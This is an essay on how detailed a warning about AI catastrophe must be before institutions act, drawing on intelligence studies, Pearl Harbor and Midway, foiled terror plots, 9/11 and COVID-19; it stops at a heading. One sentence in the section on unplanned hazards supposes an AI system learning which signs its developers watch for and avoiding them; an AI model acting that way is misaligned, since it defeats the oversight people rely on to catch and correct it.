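# How specific must a warning about AI catastrophe be before institutions act on it?

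## What makes a warning specific, and what counts as acting on it?

A warning of AI catastrophe is a notice that an AI system, or people using one, may cause harm on a very large scale. The harm might be a regional blackout, a manufactured epidemic, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions. Researchers and company heads have issued such warnings for years, mostly about frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and their successors.

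Governments and AI developers have responded very unevenly to warnings about AI, and some warnings have drawn hardly any response. Yet in April 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in bank chiefs over the hacking risks of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, in the same week that Anthropic launched it, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. One obvious explanation for the difference is detail, since a bank can do more about a named model that finds holes in software than about "AI" in general. But warnings also differ in who gives them and in how burdensome the response would be, and it is easy to mistake the effect of either for the effect of detail.

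Two older fields have studied the problem: intelligence studies, which examines how governments foresee attacks, and research on how people respond to warnings of floods, storms and accidents.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) draws on her 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. She distinguishes tactical from strategic warning by how much time each leaves to respond. Tactical warning comes when an attack is under way, or so close that the forces are in motion or beyond recall, and it goes to the commanders who must respond at once. Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures and, ideally, avert the danger. In her view, an intelligence service that warns only at the last minute has failed.

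In *Strategic Warning* (2003), Jack Davis, a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes tactical from strategic warning by how detailed each is. Tactical warning concerns a specific incident, and analysts look for the perpetrator, target, timing and method. Strategic warning relies on inference to describe a danger in general terms, so that officials can decide how prepared to be before there is any sign of a particular incident.

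The two tests usually give the same answer, because details tend to arrive late, but they can differ. Suppose a security agency learns in January which substation a gang plans to attack in June. That is a strategic warning for Grabo, because it comes early, and a tactical warning for Davis, because it is detailed. Davis's test is more useful here because the question is how much detail matters. By that test, a strategic warning is notice that a kind of danger is growing, without the time, place or method of a particular event. A tactical warning is notice of a particular event, with enough detail about time, place or method to act against it.

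Johnathan Proctor, an intelligence officer with the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, would drop the terms "strategic warning" and "tactical warning". In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) collects rival definitions based on time, the breadth of the threat or the rank of the person warned. A 2017 Defense Department handbook has three tiers: strategic warning months to years ahead, "operational" warning days to weeks ahead, and tactical warning hours ahead or less. Proctor objects that agencies can use the labels to claim work or avoid it, and that no fixed span of time suits threats that develop at different speeds.

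That is a fair objection to using the terms to divide up an organisation, but a weaker one to using them to describe what a warning contained. His point about speed also leads to the separate idea of lead time, which is the time after a warning, and before the event, in which a response can still work. Lead time has to be judged against a particular response, because a year is plenty of time to repair software but very little to negotiate a treaty.

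### The five parts of specificity

A warning is specific to the extent that it covers five things: the event, its timing, its likelihood, who or what is exposed, and what should be done. Mileti and Sorensen (1990) give a similar list in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, a review of more than 200 disaster research studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. They name five topics a public warning should cover: the hazard, guidance on what to do, location, time and source. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* still lists the same five.

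Mileti and Sorensen advise that a warning about a possible dam break should give the height and speed of the water and the streets it will reach. "Get to high ground" is poor guidance because people differ on what counts as high, so "higher than the top of City Hall" is better. The warning should also say how long people have before they must act. They found that the most effective warnings were specific about the place of impact, the protective action, the time left and the character of the risk. When a warning was vague or came only once, people spent time looking for confirmation elsewhere.

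Their list omits likelihood. They treat uncertainty mainly as a matter of tone, and recommend speaking with certainty even when the hazard is in doubt. In one of their model messages, about a bomb threat, officials say they cannot know whether there is a bomb in the skyscraper or whether it will go off at 3 p.m., but they have decided to evacuate the building now. That works when a false alarm wastes only an afternoon, but a government weighing an expensive measure against a danger years away will want to know how likely the danger is.

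Odds are hard to convey, though. Grabo cites studies in which words such as "possibly" and "probably" meant different things even to people who had spent a long time discussing the same evidence. Some agencies tried to fix the meanings, defining "probable" as 60 to 90 percent, but met considerable resistance. Numbers don't fully solve this problem either. Mileti and Sorensen note that some people hear a 50 percent chance as a certainty and others hear it as unlikely.

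A warning can be exact on one of the five parts and vague on another. The bomb message gives the building, the hour and the action, but not the likelihood. An earthquake warning from the same source is vague about exposure but clear about what to do. Officials admit that nobody can tell which buildings will stand, but add that most people will be safer if they go home now.

It is reasonable to guess that detailed warnings also help persuade governments and companies to act, but that guess needs its own evidence. These findings come from members of the public facing an emergency within hours or days, and most of the studies used only simple statistical tests. Institutions also have obstacles of their own that more detail may not remove. When scientists at the California Institute of Technology predicted an earthquake for the San Diego region, the state issued no warning, partly because officials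 were confused about their legal liability.

### The same attack in four wordings

Suppose that someone could use AI to attack a power grid. Here are four ways to warn of it, all invented.

| Type of warning | Wording | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | AI could cause disaster. | Nearly everything |
| Threat description | Within a few years, criminals or hostile states could use AI to break into a grid's control systems and black out a region for weeks. | A firm date, a probability, a named grid, a response |
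| Dated forecast | There is a 20 percent chance that by the end of next year an AI-assisted attack will cut power to a million North American customers for more than a day. | The method, a named grid, a response |
| Flaw notice | An AI model has found a flaw in the control software of 300 substations on the northern grid. An outsider can use it to open the breakers. Install the maker's fix by noon on Friday, when the details become public. | A date or probability for any attack |

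Whether a warning is specific enough depends on who receives it. The flaw notice is the warning most likely to prompt an engineer to act, though it contains no prediction and its only date is a deadline for the response. The dated forecast is much more precise as a prediction but almost useless to the same engineer, who would not know what to fix. An insurer could use it, as could a legislature setting next year's budget.

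The wordings also differ in how much action they call for. Responding to the flaw notice takes a few hours of work by people whose job it is, while someone who takes the general statement seriously may conclude that companies should stop building frontier models. If institutions act on the notice and ignore the statement, the reason may be the notice's detail or the smaller response it requires. Davis observes that even analysts with a sound tactical case struggle to persuade officials who fear spending heavily on defences that turn out to be unnecessary. Isolating the effect of specificity would require comparing a vague and a detailed warning that call for the same action, and such pairs are rare in history.

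### Scenarios, indicators, thresholds and dated forecasts

Warnings about AI often take one of four standard forms, and each is strong on different parts.

A scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold, which need not be a prediction. A month-by-month account of the grid attack would describe many events and victims but might not give a probability. A story with ten steps comes true only if all ten happen, so each added step makes the whole story less likely. Intelligence agencies still use scenarios, and Proctor describes two purposes: working out what signs a known threat would produce, and discovering threats that nobody had listed.

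Those signs are indicators. An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a danger is growing. Grabo traces the use of indicators to the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin and other crises led American analysts to list the activities that might precede an attack. For the grid, an indicator could be the share of attempts in which AI models break into a test network. A rising share would show that the danger is growing, but not when an attack would happen.

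A threshold is a level of some measure, set in advance, at which a stated response is due. In the break-in example, a 50% success rate becomes a threshold if a developer promises to withhold any model that exceeds it. A threshold is the only one of the four forms that includes a response.

A dated forecast is a prediction that something will happen by a stated date, ideally with a probability, like the one in the table. Anyone can check it afterwards, but it may leave open what to do in the meantime.

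### Who gives the warning

Source was the fifth topic on Mileti and Sorensen's list, but it is not part of specificity. An anonymous letter that names the threatened substation and the hour is specific, even though it is hard to believe. If a national academy of sciences declares only that AI threatens critical infrastructure, the warning is easy to believe but hard to use.

Grabo stresses that leaders must know they have been warned and have enough confidence in those who warn them to act. Henry Kissinger, as US national security adviser, reputedly told the intelligence services, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Receptivity, the willingness of decision makers to believe a warning and act on it, depends on them as well as on the messenger. Proctor cites Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who look for the causes of unheeded warnings in four places: the warning, the decision makers,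 the person who predicts and the critics.

Credibility and detail affect each other. Detail gives listeners something to check, but Mileti and Sorensen caution that a wrong detail, such as calling Broad Street "Board Street", can make people doubt everything else in the message. They also found that no single source is credible to everyone, so they recommend that officials, scientists and other experts issue a warning together. When a well-known laboratory publishes a detailed warning and a government responds, it can be very hard to tell whether the government responded to the detail or to the laboratory's name.

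### Four levels of action

"Acting on a warning" covers anything from a speech to a statute, so it helps to sort responses into four levels:

- **Attention.** Officials or executives take up the subject. They hold a hearing, call a meeting or commission a study.
- **Preparation.** They spend money or change plans in order to be readier, and leave AI itself alone. The grid operator installs the fix and rehearses restarting by hand.
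- **Voluntary limits.** A developer restrains itself, for instance by withholding a model, and remains free to change its mind.
- **Binding limits.** A law or another enforceable rule restrains developers whether they like it or not.

The order reflects how firmly each response restrains AI development, not how much good it does. Repairing 300 substations could easily prevent more harm than a weak law.

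Proctor sets a lower bar than any of these. He requires only that a successful warning lead a decision maker to a distinct decision, which may be to do nothing. That is sensible for an intelligence analyst, who is not supposed to make policy. But outsiders can seldom tell a considered refusal from neglect, so they have to judge by visible action, and some warnings that look ignored will have been considered and rejected.

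### Why the record misleads

People remember a warning when disaster follows it. Official inquiries, such as the 9/11 Commission, then search the files for what officials knew. Nobody holds an inquiry into a false alarm, and a warning that prevented a disaster is nearly as hard to find, because "a non-event attracts no attention", as Grabo remarks, and it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted anything.

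A hypothetical example shows how studying only disasters can hide the effect of specificity. Suppose institutions receive 100 specific warnings and 100 vague ones, and half of each kind are true. They heed 80 of the specific warnings and 20 of the vague ones, heeding true and false warnings at the same rate, and heeding a true warning always prevents the disaster. Fifty disasters follow, 10 after specific warnings and 40 after vague ones. A historian who studies only those 50 will find that institutions ignored every warning, and won't see that they heeded specific warnings four times as often. The split of 10 to 40 is a clue only if the historian knows how many warnings of each kind there were.

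Hindsight bias adds to the difficulty. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines it as the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened than one would have beforehand. An essay on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *Hindsight bias*, describes an experiment about a city that had taken no precautions against a flood. Participants were told to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of flooding was above 10 percent. Among those who did not know the outcome, 76 percent thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Among those who knew that the flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent, and 56 percent still did when explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias.

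A similar caution applies to the lone person who turns out to have been right. Grabo writes that there has probably never been a warning failure without one. But she also describes a wide spread of opinion before most crises, and with enough opinions, somebody will be right by luck.

Cases where institutions acted have a different weakness, because the action may have had causes other than the warning. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that many of the bank chiefs at the April 2026 meeting were already in town for another event. That must have made a quick response easier. The best evidence that a warning caused an action is a close match between what the warning contained and what people then did. For example, if the operators of those 300 substations install the maker's fix by Friday noon, they almost certainly did so because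 of the notice. It is much harder to credit a broad AI warning when a legislature passes a broad AI law a year later, because many other things could have led to the law.

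## Must a warning name the time and place of an attack?

Scholars of surprise attack have argued since the 1960s about how much detail a warning needs before anyone acts on it. Their evidence is unusually good because inquiries and opened archives often show what officials knew, when they knew it and what they did next.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) framed this debate. Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, argued that in 1941 the US government already had enough information to foresee Japan's attack on the fleet in Hawaii, but it was scattered across several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. Some was lost in "noise", signals that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. If Wohlstetter is right, collecting more detail may not help much, because analysts must still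 find the details that matter in a larger volume of information.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts doubted that any reorganisation could solve the problem of intelligence failure, because evidence stays ambiguous, judgment stays ambivalent and reforms weaken over time. He blamed most major failures on the psychology of leaders rather than on analysts who missed the data. James Wirtz's *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) restates Betts's position as a paradox: accurate signals are always available before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable.

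Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, thinks most of those signals were of the wrong kind. He says in the Turkish journal İÇAD's *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024) that they are usually long-term, big-picture warnings, which leaders cannot use to stop an attack. His theory of preventive action, set out in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), requires intelligence officers to supply precise, tactical-level warning and decision makers to be receptive to it. He does not think more imagination or cleverer analysis would have made the difference.

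### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Dahl mainly compares two attacks that involved the same country, enemy and ocean. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Six months later it sent its carriers to attack Midway, a small American base northwest of Hawaii, and this time the US Navy was waiting.

Before Pearl Harbor, American Navy intelligence had expected since October 1941 that Japan would first attack in early December, according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024). On 27 November, Washington sent a formal war warning that listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. Japan did attack all three, the first two on the opening day of the war and Borneo a week later. But the warning did not list Hawaii, and naming likely targets can reassure people in places that are not named.

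That seems to have happened in Hawaii. The two commanders there, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, discussed the message and concluded that the attack would come in the western Pacific. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) adds that they appear to have relied on Washington for a timely tactical warning if Hawaii became a target. Their superiors in Washington appear to have assumed that the November message would make the two men more vigilant, and did not look closely at what they were doing.

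The later signs were more specific but easy to explain away. Japan's carriers fell silent on the radio, and Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, assumed they were still in home waters. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty took them for American bombers due from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

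The Navy knew far more before Midway. Codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort had worked for months on the Japanese naval code JN-25 and could now read some of the messages, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The messages described an operation against a place called "AF". Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) describes how the codebreakers confirmed that AF was Midway. They had Midway report by uncoded radio that it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water.

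On 27 May Layton told Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, that he expected the Japanese carriers to attack on 4 June and American aircraft to sight them on a bearing of 325 degrees, about 175 miles from Midway. Nimitz believed him and stationed the American carriers northeast of the island. Their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

Layton's forecast was precise, but nobody could be sure it was right. In *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (1944), Captain Laurance Safford, a Navy codebreaker, stresses the risk that Nimitz and the codebreakers took. Nimitz had already committed his carriers when the first contact with the Japanese force, on 3 June, confirmed the forecast.

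The comparison supports Dahl, but it cannot show how much of the difference came from precision, because receptivity changed as well. Nimitz remembered Pearl Harbor, and the country was already at war. Two reviews of Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* disagree about what he found. Reinhold reports that Hawaii lacked tactical intelligence and that decision makers responded poorly to what they had. Sculerati reads him as finding that officers had the information both times, and that the major difference was whether commanders would listen. Dahl did find some tactical warnings before Pearl Harbor. E-International Relations' *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater* cites him for several specific signs of possible hostile action around Hawaii, among a larger number of strategic ones.

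Personal trust is another possible explanation. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016), an article in *Intelligence and National Security*, attributes the two outcomes to the influence of two men, and gives weight to an analyst who convinced Nimitz that his work was trustworthy. Dahl would probably not object, since he expects close working relationships to foster receptivity. But if trust was the main reason Nimitz acted, he might have acted on a vaguer forecast from the same analyst.

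### The New York landmarks plot

In February 1993 Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center in New York. Soon afterwards another group planned to bomb several of the city's landmarks, including two road tunnels, a federal office building and the United Nations headquarters. An informant inside the group was reporting to the FBI. Agents arrested the men at a house in Queens, where they were mixing fertiliser and fuel in steel drums.

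In a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, Dahl uses this case to rule out reorganisation as the reason the agencies improved. The same agencies that stopped the landmarks plot had failed to stop the World Trade Center bombing only a few months before. He thinks the bombing pushed investigators to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen to what they found.

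Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, then looked for the same pattern in a much larger set of cases: 176 plots and attacks against American targets that had failed since 1987. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders had stopped 128 of them, of which 89 were domestic. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of the 89. Intercepted communications helped stop 11, and the questioning of detainees 7. He concludes that most plots fail because the authorities learn exactly what particular people are planning, and rarely because a brilliant analyst connects scattered clues.

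Dahl's study is good evidence about which sources are useful, but weaker evidence that only precise warnings work. To arrest a plotter, the police need to know whom to arrest, so almost any plot that ends in arrests will involve precise information. General defences, such as barriers around a building, may discourage attacks so early that they never appear on a list of failed plots. Dahl also acknowledges that he studied only failed plots. Police may have had informants close to some of the attacks that succeeded.

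An informant also often lets the authorities choose when to act. In 2006 an electronics shop employee in New Jersey told the police about a video in which men fired weapons and chanted. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. It arrested the men, who were planning to attack the Fort Dix army base, only when they tried to buy machine guns. The agents could wait for more detail because they were watching the plotters the whole time, and few other dangers can be watched so closely.

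### When precision or receptivity is missing

Dahl's two conditions changed together between Pearl Harbor and Midway, so cases where only one held are more revealing. Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack more than a year in advance. Copple writes that officials dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative" because they thought Hamas could not carry it out. The plan described the method of attack in detail but did not give the date. Dahl regards the case as a failure of receptivity, and says that Israeli leaders also seem to have disregarded tactical signs in the final days. The case fits his theory, which requires both conditions, but it fits Betts's equally well.

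In the case of the Lackawanna Six, named after their town near Buffalo, New York, receptive officials by contrast acted on a warning that described no attack. In 2001 an anonymous letter gave the FBI the names of eight men who had supposedly attended an al-Qaeda training camp. The FBI began watching the men that June, but its concern grew only after September 11. It arrested the six in 2002, after one of them sent an ambiguous e-mail about a "very huge" meal. Investigators found no firm evidence of a planned attack, so the warning may well have been a false alarm, and many observers called the case overkill.

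A warning can also meet both conditions and still prevent nothing if those who receive it have no effective response. American and British intelligence warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before the invasion of February 2022, and the United States correctly predicted when it would start. Copple writes that the French and German governments were caught off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. The American government believed the warning, but Russia invaded anyway. Reinhold makes a similar point about two of Dahl's older cases, the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, noting that Dahl never explains what American leaders could have done to prevent them, even if they had been perfectly receptive.

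Reinhold also finds Dahl's nine shorter military cases too cursory to add much, and complains that Dahl examines the 1973 Arab-Israeli war only from the American perspective. Sculerati's main objection is that military commanders are used to uncertainty and may act on incomplete information from a source they trust, while law enforcement officials often set such information aside because they have to build a case for court. If so, the precision a warning needs depends partly on the recipient's job, and a standard drawn from FBI investigations may be too high for other institutions.

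Receptivity is also a weak explanation when the only evidence for it is whether leaders acted, because the reasoning is then circular. The idea is useful only where there is separate evidence for it, such as Nimitz's trust in his analyst.

### Waiting for an unambiguous warning

Military planners sometimes assume that they will receive an "unambiguous warning", a clear sign of imminent war, in time to finish their preparations. Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, attended a planning session where American officers tried to define the term. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they began.

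The 1973 war is Copple's main example of the danger. Israel expected at least 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack, enough to call up its reserves. Its intelligence services assumed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range air power and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack, an informal checklist known as "the Concept". Egypt instead planned a ground assault across the Suez Canal. It had held exercises near the border every year since the late 1960s, so Israel was used to seeing troops there. Shortly before the attack, Egypt announced that it was releasing 20,000 reservists. Israel began a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October, the day the war started, instead of at least two days before as planned.

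Copple concludes that governments should make plans they can set in motion on ambiguous warning based on an enemy's posture and readiness for war. Following this advice is expensive, because ambiguous signs are common and most mobilisations cost a lot of money. Copple does not work out how many false alarms a country should accept. Blum and Pate-Cornell (2015), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat the choice between warning now and waiting to learn more as a problem in probability.

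Copple and Dahl also disagree about Pearl Harbor. Copple thinks Kimmel and Short had ample warning, while Dahl thinks little of what they had was precise enough. Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify which response the warning had to support. The two commanders could have put their gun crews on alert without knowing the target, but to set an ambush like the one at Midway, they would have needed to know the date of the attack and the position of the Japanese fleet.

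Pearl Harbor also shows how the choice of responses narrows as a warning becomes more detailed.

| Time before the attack | What American officers had | What they could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven months | A memo from Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, the naval commandant in Hawaii, that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor | Strengthen the air defences, send more patrol aircraft, base the fleet elsewhere |
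| Ten days | A war warning that listed other places | Fly long-range patrols, disperse aircraft, put crews on alert |
| About an hour | A radar contact with approaching aircraft | Sound the alarm, launch some fighters |

In the top row, Bloch had the place and method right almost a year ahead, and Israel later had Hamas's method in advance too. The date came late, as did any confirmation that the attack was coming. This complicates the common view that detail comes last. People can build air defences without knowing the date, but they need it to decide when to sound an alarm.

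The main limit on Dahl's argument is that budgets, treaties and new defences take months or years, so governments have to decide on them from strategic warning. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, tie this kind of warning to threats that require a policy decision. If governments wait for a warning as precise as Layton's, they will have only emergency measures left. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), that people cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, which is usually too late.

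### A hazard with no attacker

Dahl (2020) later applied his theory to COVID-19 in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*. He describes strategic warnings that did not prevent the disaster, specific intelligence that came too late, and leaders who were not receptive. In testimony in January 2019, the US Director of National Intelligence warned of a large-scale outbreak of a contagious disease, but also of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. Dahl thinks that leaders need something more specific before they can decide where to act. The virus reached the United States around late January 2020 and at first spread at levels too low for the country's surveillance systems to detect.

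On 7 February President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than severe flu, but Trump took no decisive action. Evidently, knowing about a danger is not enough to make a leader act. Dahl does not put all the blame on Trump, because many other countries failed in similar ways. In his later book on the pandemic, Dahl argues that another president would have done no better without earlier and more specific warning, according to Ikani's review, *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2024).

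Ikani also reports Dahl's finding that years of strategic warnings did not persuade decision makers to improve medical surveillance. This makes it hard to treat strategic and tactical warnings as alternatives, because somebody has to pay for tests and laboratories before there is a particular outbreak to detect. If decision makers don't act on the strategic warning, the tactical one may never come.

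Early investment can also bring direct benefits. The Cipher Brief's *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*, another review of the book, credits a rapid-vaccine programme begun in 2008 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with laying the groundwork for a COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody in 2008 could have said which virus would come, or when. The programme did not stop the pandemic, but it suggests that preparation can begin without tactical detail.

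Dahl's point about trust applies with little change to hazards that nobody plans, such as pandemics. A health minister needs to know and believe the epidemiologists, much as Nimitz needed to know and believe Layton. Dahl's advice to collect more precise intelligence is harder to apply. Codebreakers could find the date of the Midway attack in May 1942 because Japanese orders already contained it, but no document in January 2019 contained the date of the next pandemic. For unplanned hazards, better collection means measuring the hazard itself, and some details cannot exist until the event has begun.

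Human enemies can deceive those watching them, as Egypt did by holding false exercises. Deception is less of a problem with epidemics, although officials may hide an outbreak, and Chinese authorities blocked disease reporting in the first weeks of COVID-19. Authorities can also sometimes stop an attack altogether, as the FBI did when it arrested the landmarks plotters, whereas detecting an epidemic early usually only makes it easier to contain.

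An AI catastrophe may or may not involve a human plan that can be discovered. Criminals who use AI to attack a power grid have a plan that an informant can reveal, so most of Dahl's comparison applies to them. In a loss of control, there may be no such plan, but deception could still matter if an AI system learned which signs its developers were watching for and avoided them.

The comparison helps least here, because loss of control also lacks an earlier catastrophe of the same kind. Both of Dahl's main examples of success came within months of a disaster caused by a similar enemy: Pearl Harbor preceded Midway, and the World Trade Center bombing preceded the landmarks plot. Dahl says those disasters helped make leaders listen. Even the disease surveillance that worked in 2020 owed much to earlier outbreaks of SARS and Ebola. Without such a precedent, a smaller incident may still lead officials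 to listen to warnings of a first catastrophe, if they accept that the incident belongs to the same kind of danger.

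## Did past warnings fail for lack of imagination?

In Dahl's theory, leaders need precise warnings and a willingness to hear them, and imagination plays little part. By contrast, the 9/11 Commission, the official bipartisan inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, concluded in 2004 that "the most important failure was one of imagination".

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, describes failures of four kinds:

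- **Imagination.** Leaders knew that al-Qaeda was dangerous but did not grasp how many people it might kill, or how soon. It had killed fewer than 50 Americans by then. Even Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote of "hundreds" of dead when he asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to picture the day after an attack.
- **Policy.** Neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration formally debated invading Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its bases. Neither president retaliated for the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000.
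- **Capabilities.** The air defence command, NORAD, planned for hijacked aircraft only if they came from overseas.
- **Management.** The CIA learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It did not tell the FBI at the time.

"Imagination" is an odd name for the main problem, because the commission's own evidence shows that several people had imagined something close to the attack. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no procedure for getting the president's permission to shoot, and the exercise ended without a solution. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways Osama bin Laden might use an airliner. They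 thought it unlikely, since hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. NORAD planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea.

The commission knew all this, and it wanted the government to make imagination routine, even bureaucratic. Intelligence agencies already had a method for this, developed after Pearl Harbor and refined against the Soviet Union. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, choose indicators for the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators, and adopt defences that might stop the attack or give earlier warning.

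Nobody applied this method to aircraft. The commission believes that if the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had done so, it would soon have seen that the plotters' hardest task was to find a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious indicator. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorists interested in aircraft training. In August authorities in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school, and CIA officers briefed their director on the case under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on the warnings because nobody had already identified flight training as an indicator.

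### The warnings of summer 2001

Clarke told the commission that a warning of suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, and probably hundreds of thousands. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, named after a remark by the CIA director, George Tenet, goes through the ones that reached senior officials that summer. These are typical:

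| Date in 2001 | Warning | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | An anonymous caller told a US embassy that bin Laden's supporters planned an attack in the United States with "high explosives" | Target, date, corroboration |
| Late May | Terrorists might take American hostages abroad to free prisoners, perhaps by hijacking an aircraft | Place, date |
| 22 June | A suicide attack on an American target was possible within days | Place, target |
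| 28 June | Clarke told Rice that a major attack, or several, was likely in July | Place, target, method |
| 2 July | The FBI told police that attacks on American targets abroad were possible, and asked for "extreme vigilance" | Date, target, any particular steps to take |
| Late August | Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda figure, was considering attacks in the United States | Target, date, method |

The warnings were strongest on timing and likelihood. Some of the dates were wrong, but reports in mid-July suggested that bin Laden had postponed his plans by perhaps two months, which was about right. When a warning mentioned a place, it was usually overseas. The commission could not say whether any of these reports concerned the plot that succeeded.

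The government did a great deal abroad. US Central Command put troops in six countries on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed after a threat against it. Operations against al-Qaeda cells involved 20 countries. At home, Clarke called in officials from the immigration service, the FAA, the Coast Guard and other agencies on 5 July. They came away believing they could not send advisories to their field offices. The immigration official asked for a summary she could share but never received one. The FAA held 27 special security briefings for airlines between May and the attacks, but none discussed suicide hijackings. It introduced no new security measures.

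Few historical cases allow a better comparison of specific and vague warnings, because the enemy, the months and most of the officials were the same. The agencies acted far more where the warnings named places. But Roger Cressey, who worked with Clarke, told the commission that the agencies overseas also had a "playbook" for such threats. The domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to make one. A more specific warning would quite possibly have left them just as unsure what to do.

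### The President's Daily Brief of 6 August

President Bush had asked his intelligence briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. Two CIA analysts who helped write the answer, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US," saw it as a chance to say that the danger at home was current and serious. It was the 36th item about bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the president's daily briefings that year, and the first about a possible attack inside the country.

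The text was well under two pages long. Its evidence about possible attacks included an uncorroborated 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to free prisoners, the May telephone call about explosives, and suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks". As for possible targets, it named Washington as a place where bin Laden had wanted to retaliate, and noted that people had recently watched federal buildings in New York. It gave no date or probability and recommended nothing. The only response it mentioned was the roughly 70 FBI investigations already under way that the bureau considered related to bin Laden.

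Bush told the commission that he took the brief to be historical and found the 70 investigations heartening. His reading is understandable, since most of the brief's evidence dated from 1997 to 1999. But the figure of 70 was less reliable than it looked, because the CIA had repeated what the FBI told it and nobody had checked. The next day, the CIA sent a shorter version, the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief *Terrorism* (2001), to a wider group of officials. It kept the alarming headline but, according to the commission, left out the hijackings, the surveillance in New York and the investigations. Neither version led the National Security Council or Clarke's interagency group to meet about an attack in the United States.

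### The millennium plots

Twenty months earlier the US government had behaved quite differently. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, two of them American citizens, who were planning several bombings. As the news came in on 4 December, Clarke wrote to the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, that if Tenet was right about a series of attacks at the millennium, "we will need to make some decisions NOW" (9/11 Commission, 2004). Soon afterwards a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to blow up Los Angeles airport.

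For a few weeks, airport managers, local police and others received information they normally never saw. The FBI was unusually open, and members of the public swamped its field offices with calls.

These warnings had a date, a target and a man in custody, and that specificity seems to have helped, but the commission also gives other reasons for the response. People were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the year, and television news covered the arrests heavily. "Terrorism had a face", the commission wrote of Ressam. In summer 2001, by contrast, almost everything was secret, so the public had nothing to watch for. The head of the Counterterrorist Center told Rice that he rated the threat 8 out of 10 for the millennium and 7 in May 2001, which suggests that the difference in alarm was small.

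The mobilisation did not last. A review in 2000 drew attention to weak border security, but President Clinton and his advisers left office without improving it much. The arrests had given officials a reason to stay on alert for a few weeks, but rebuilding border controls would have taken years, and by the time of the review the plotters were in prison and the date had passed.

### Posner's objection

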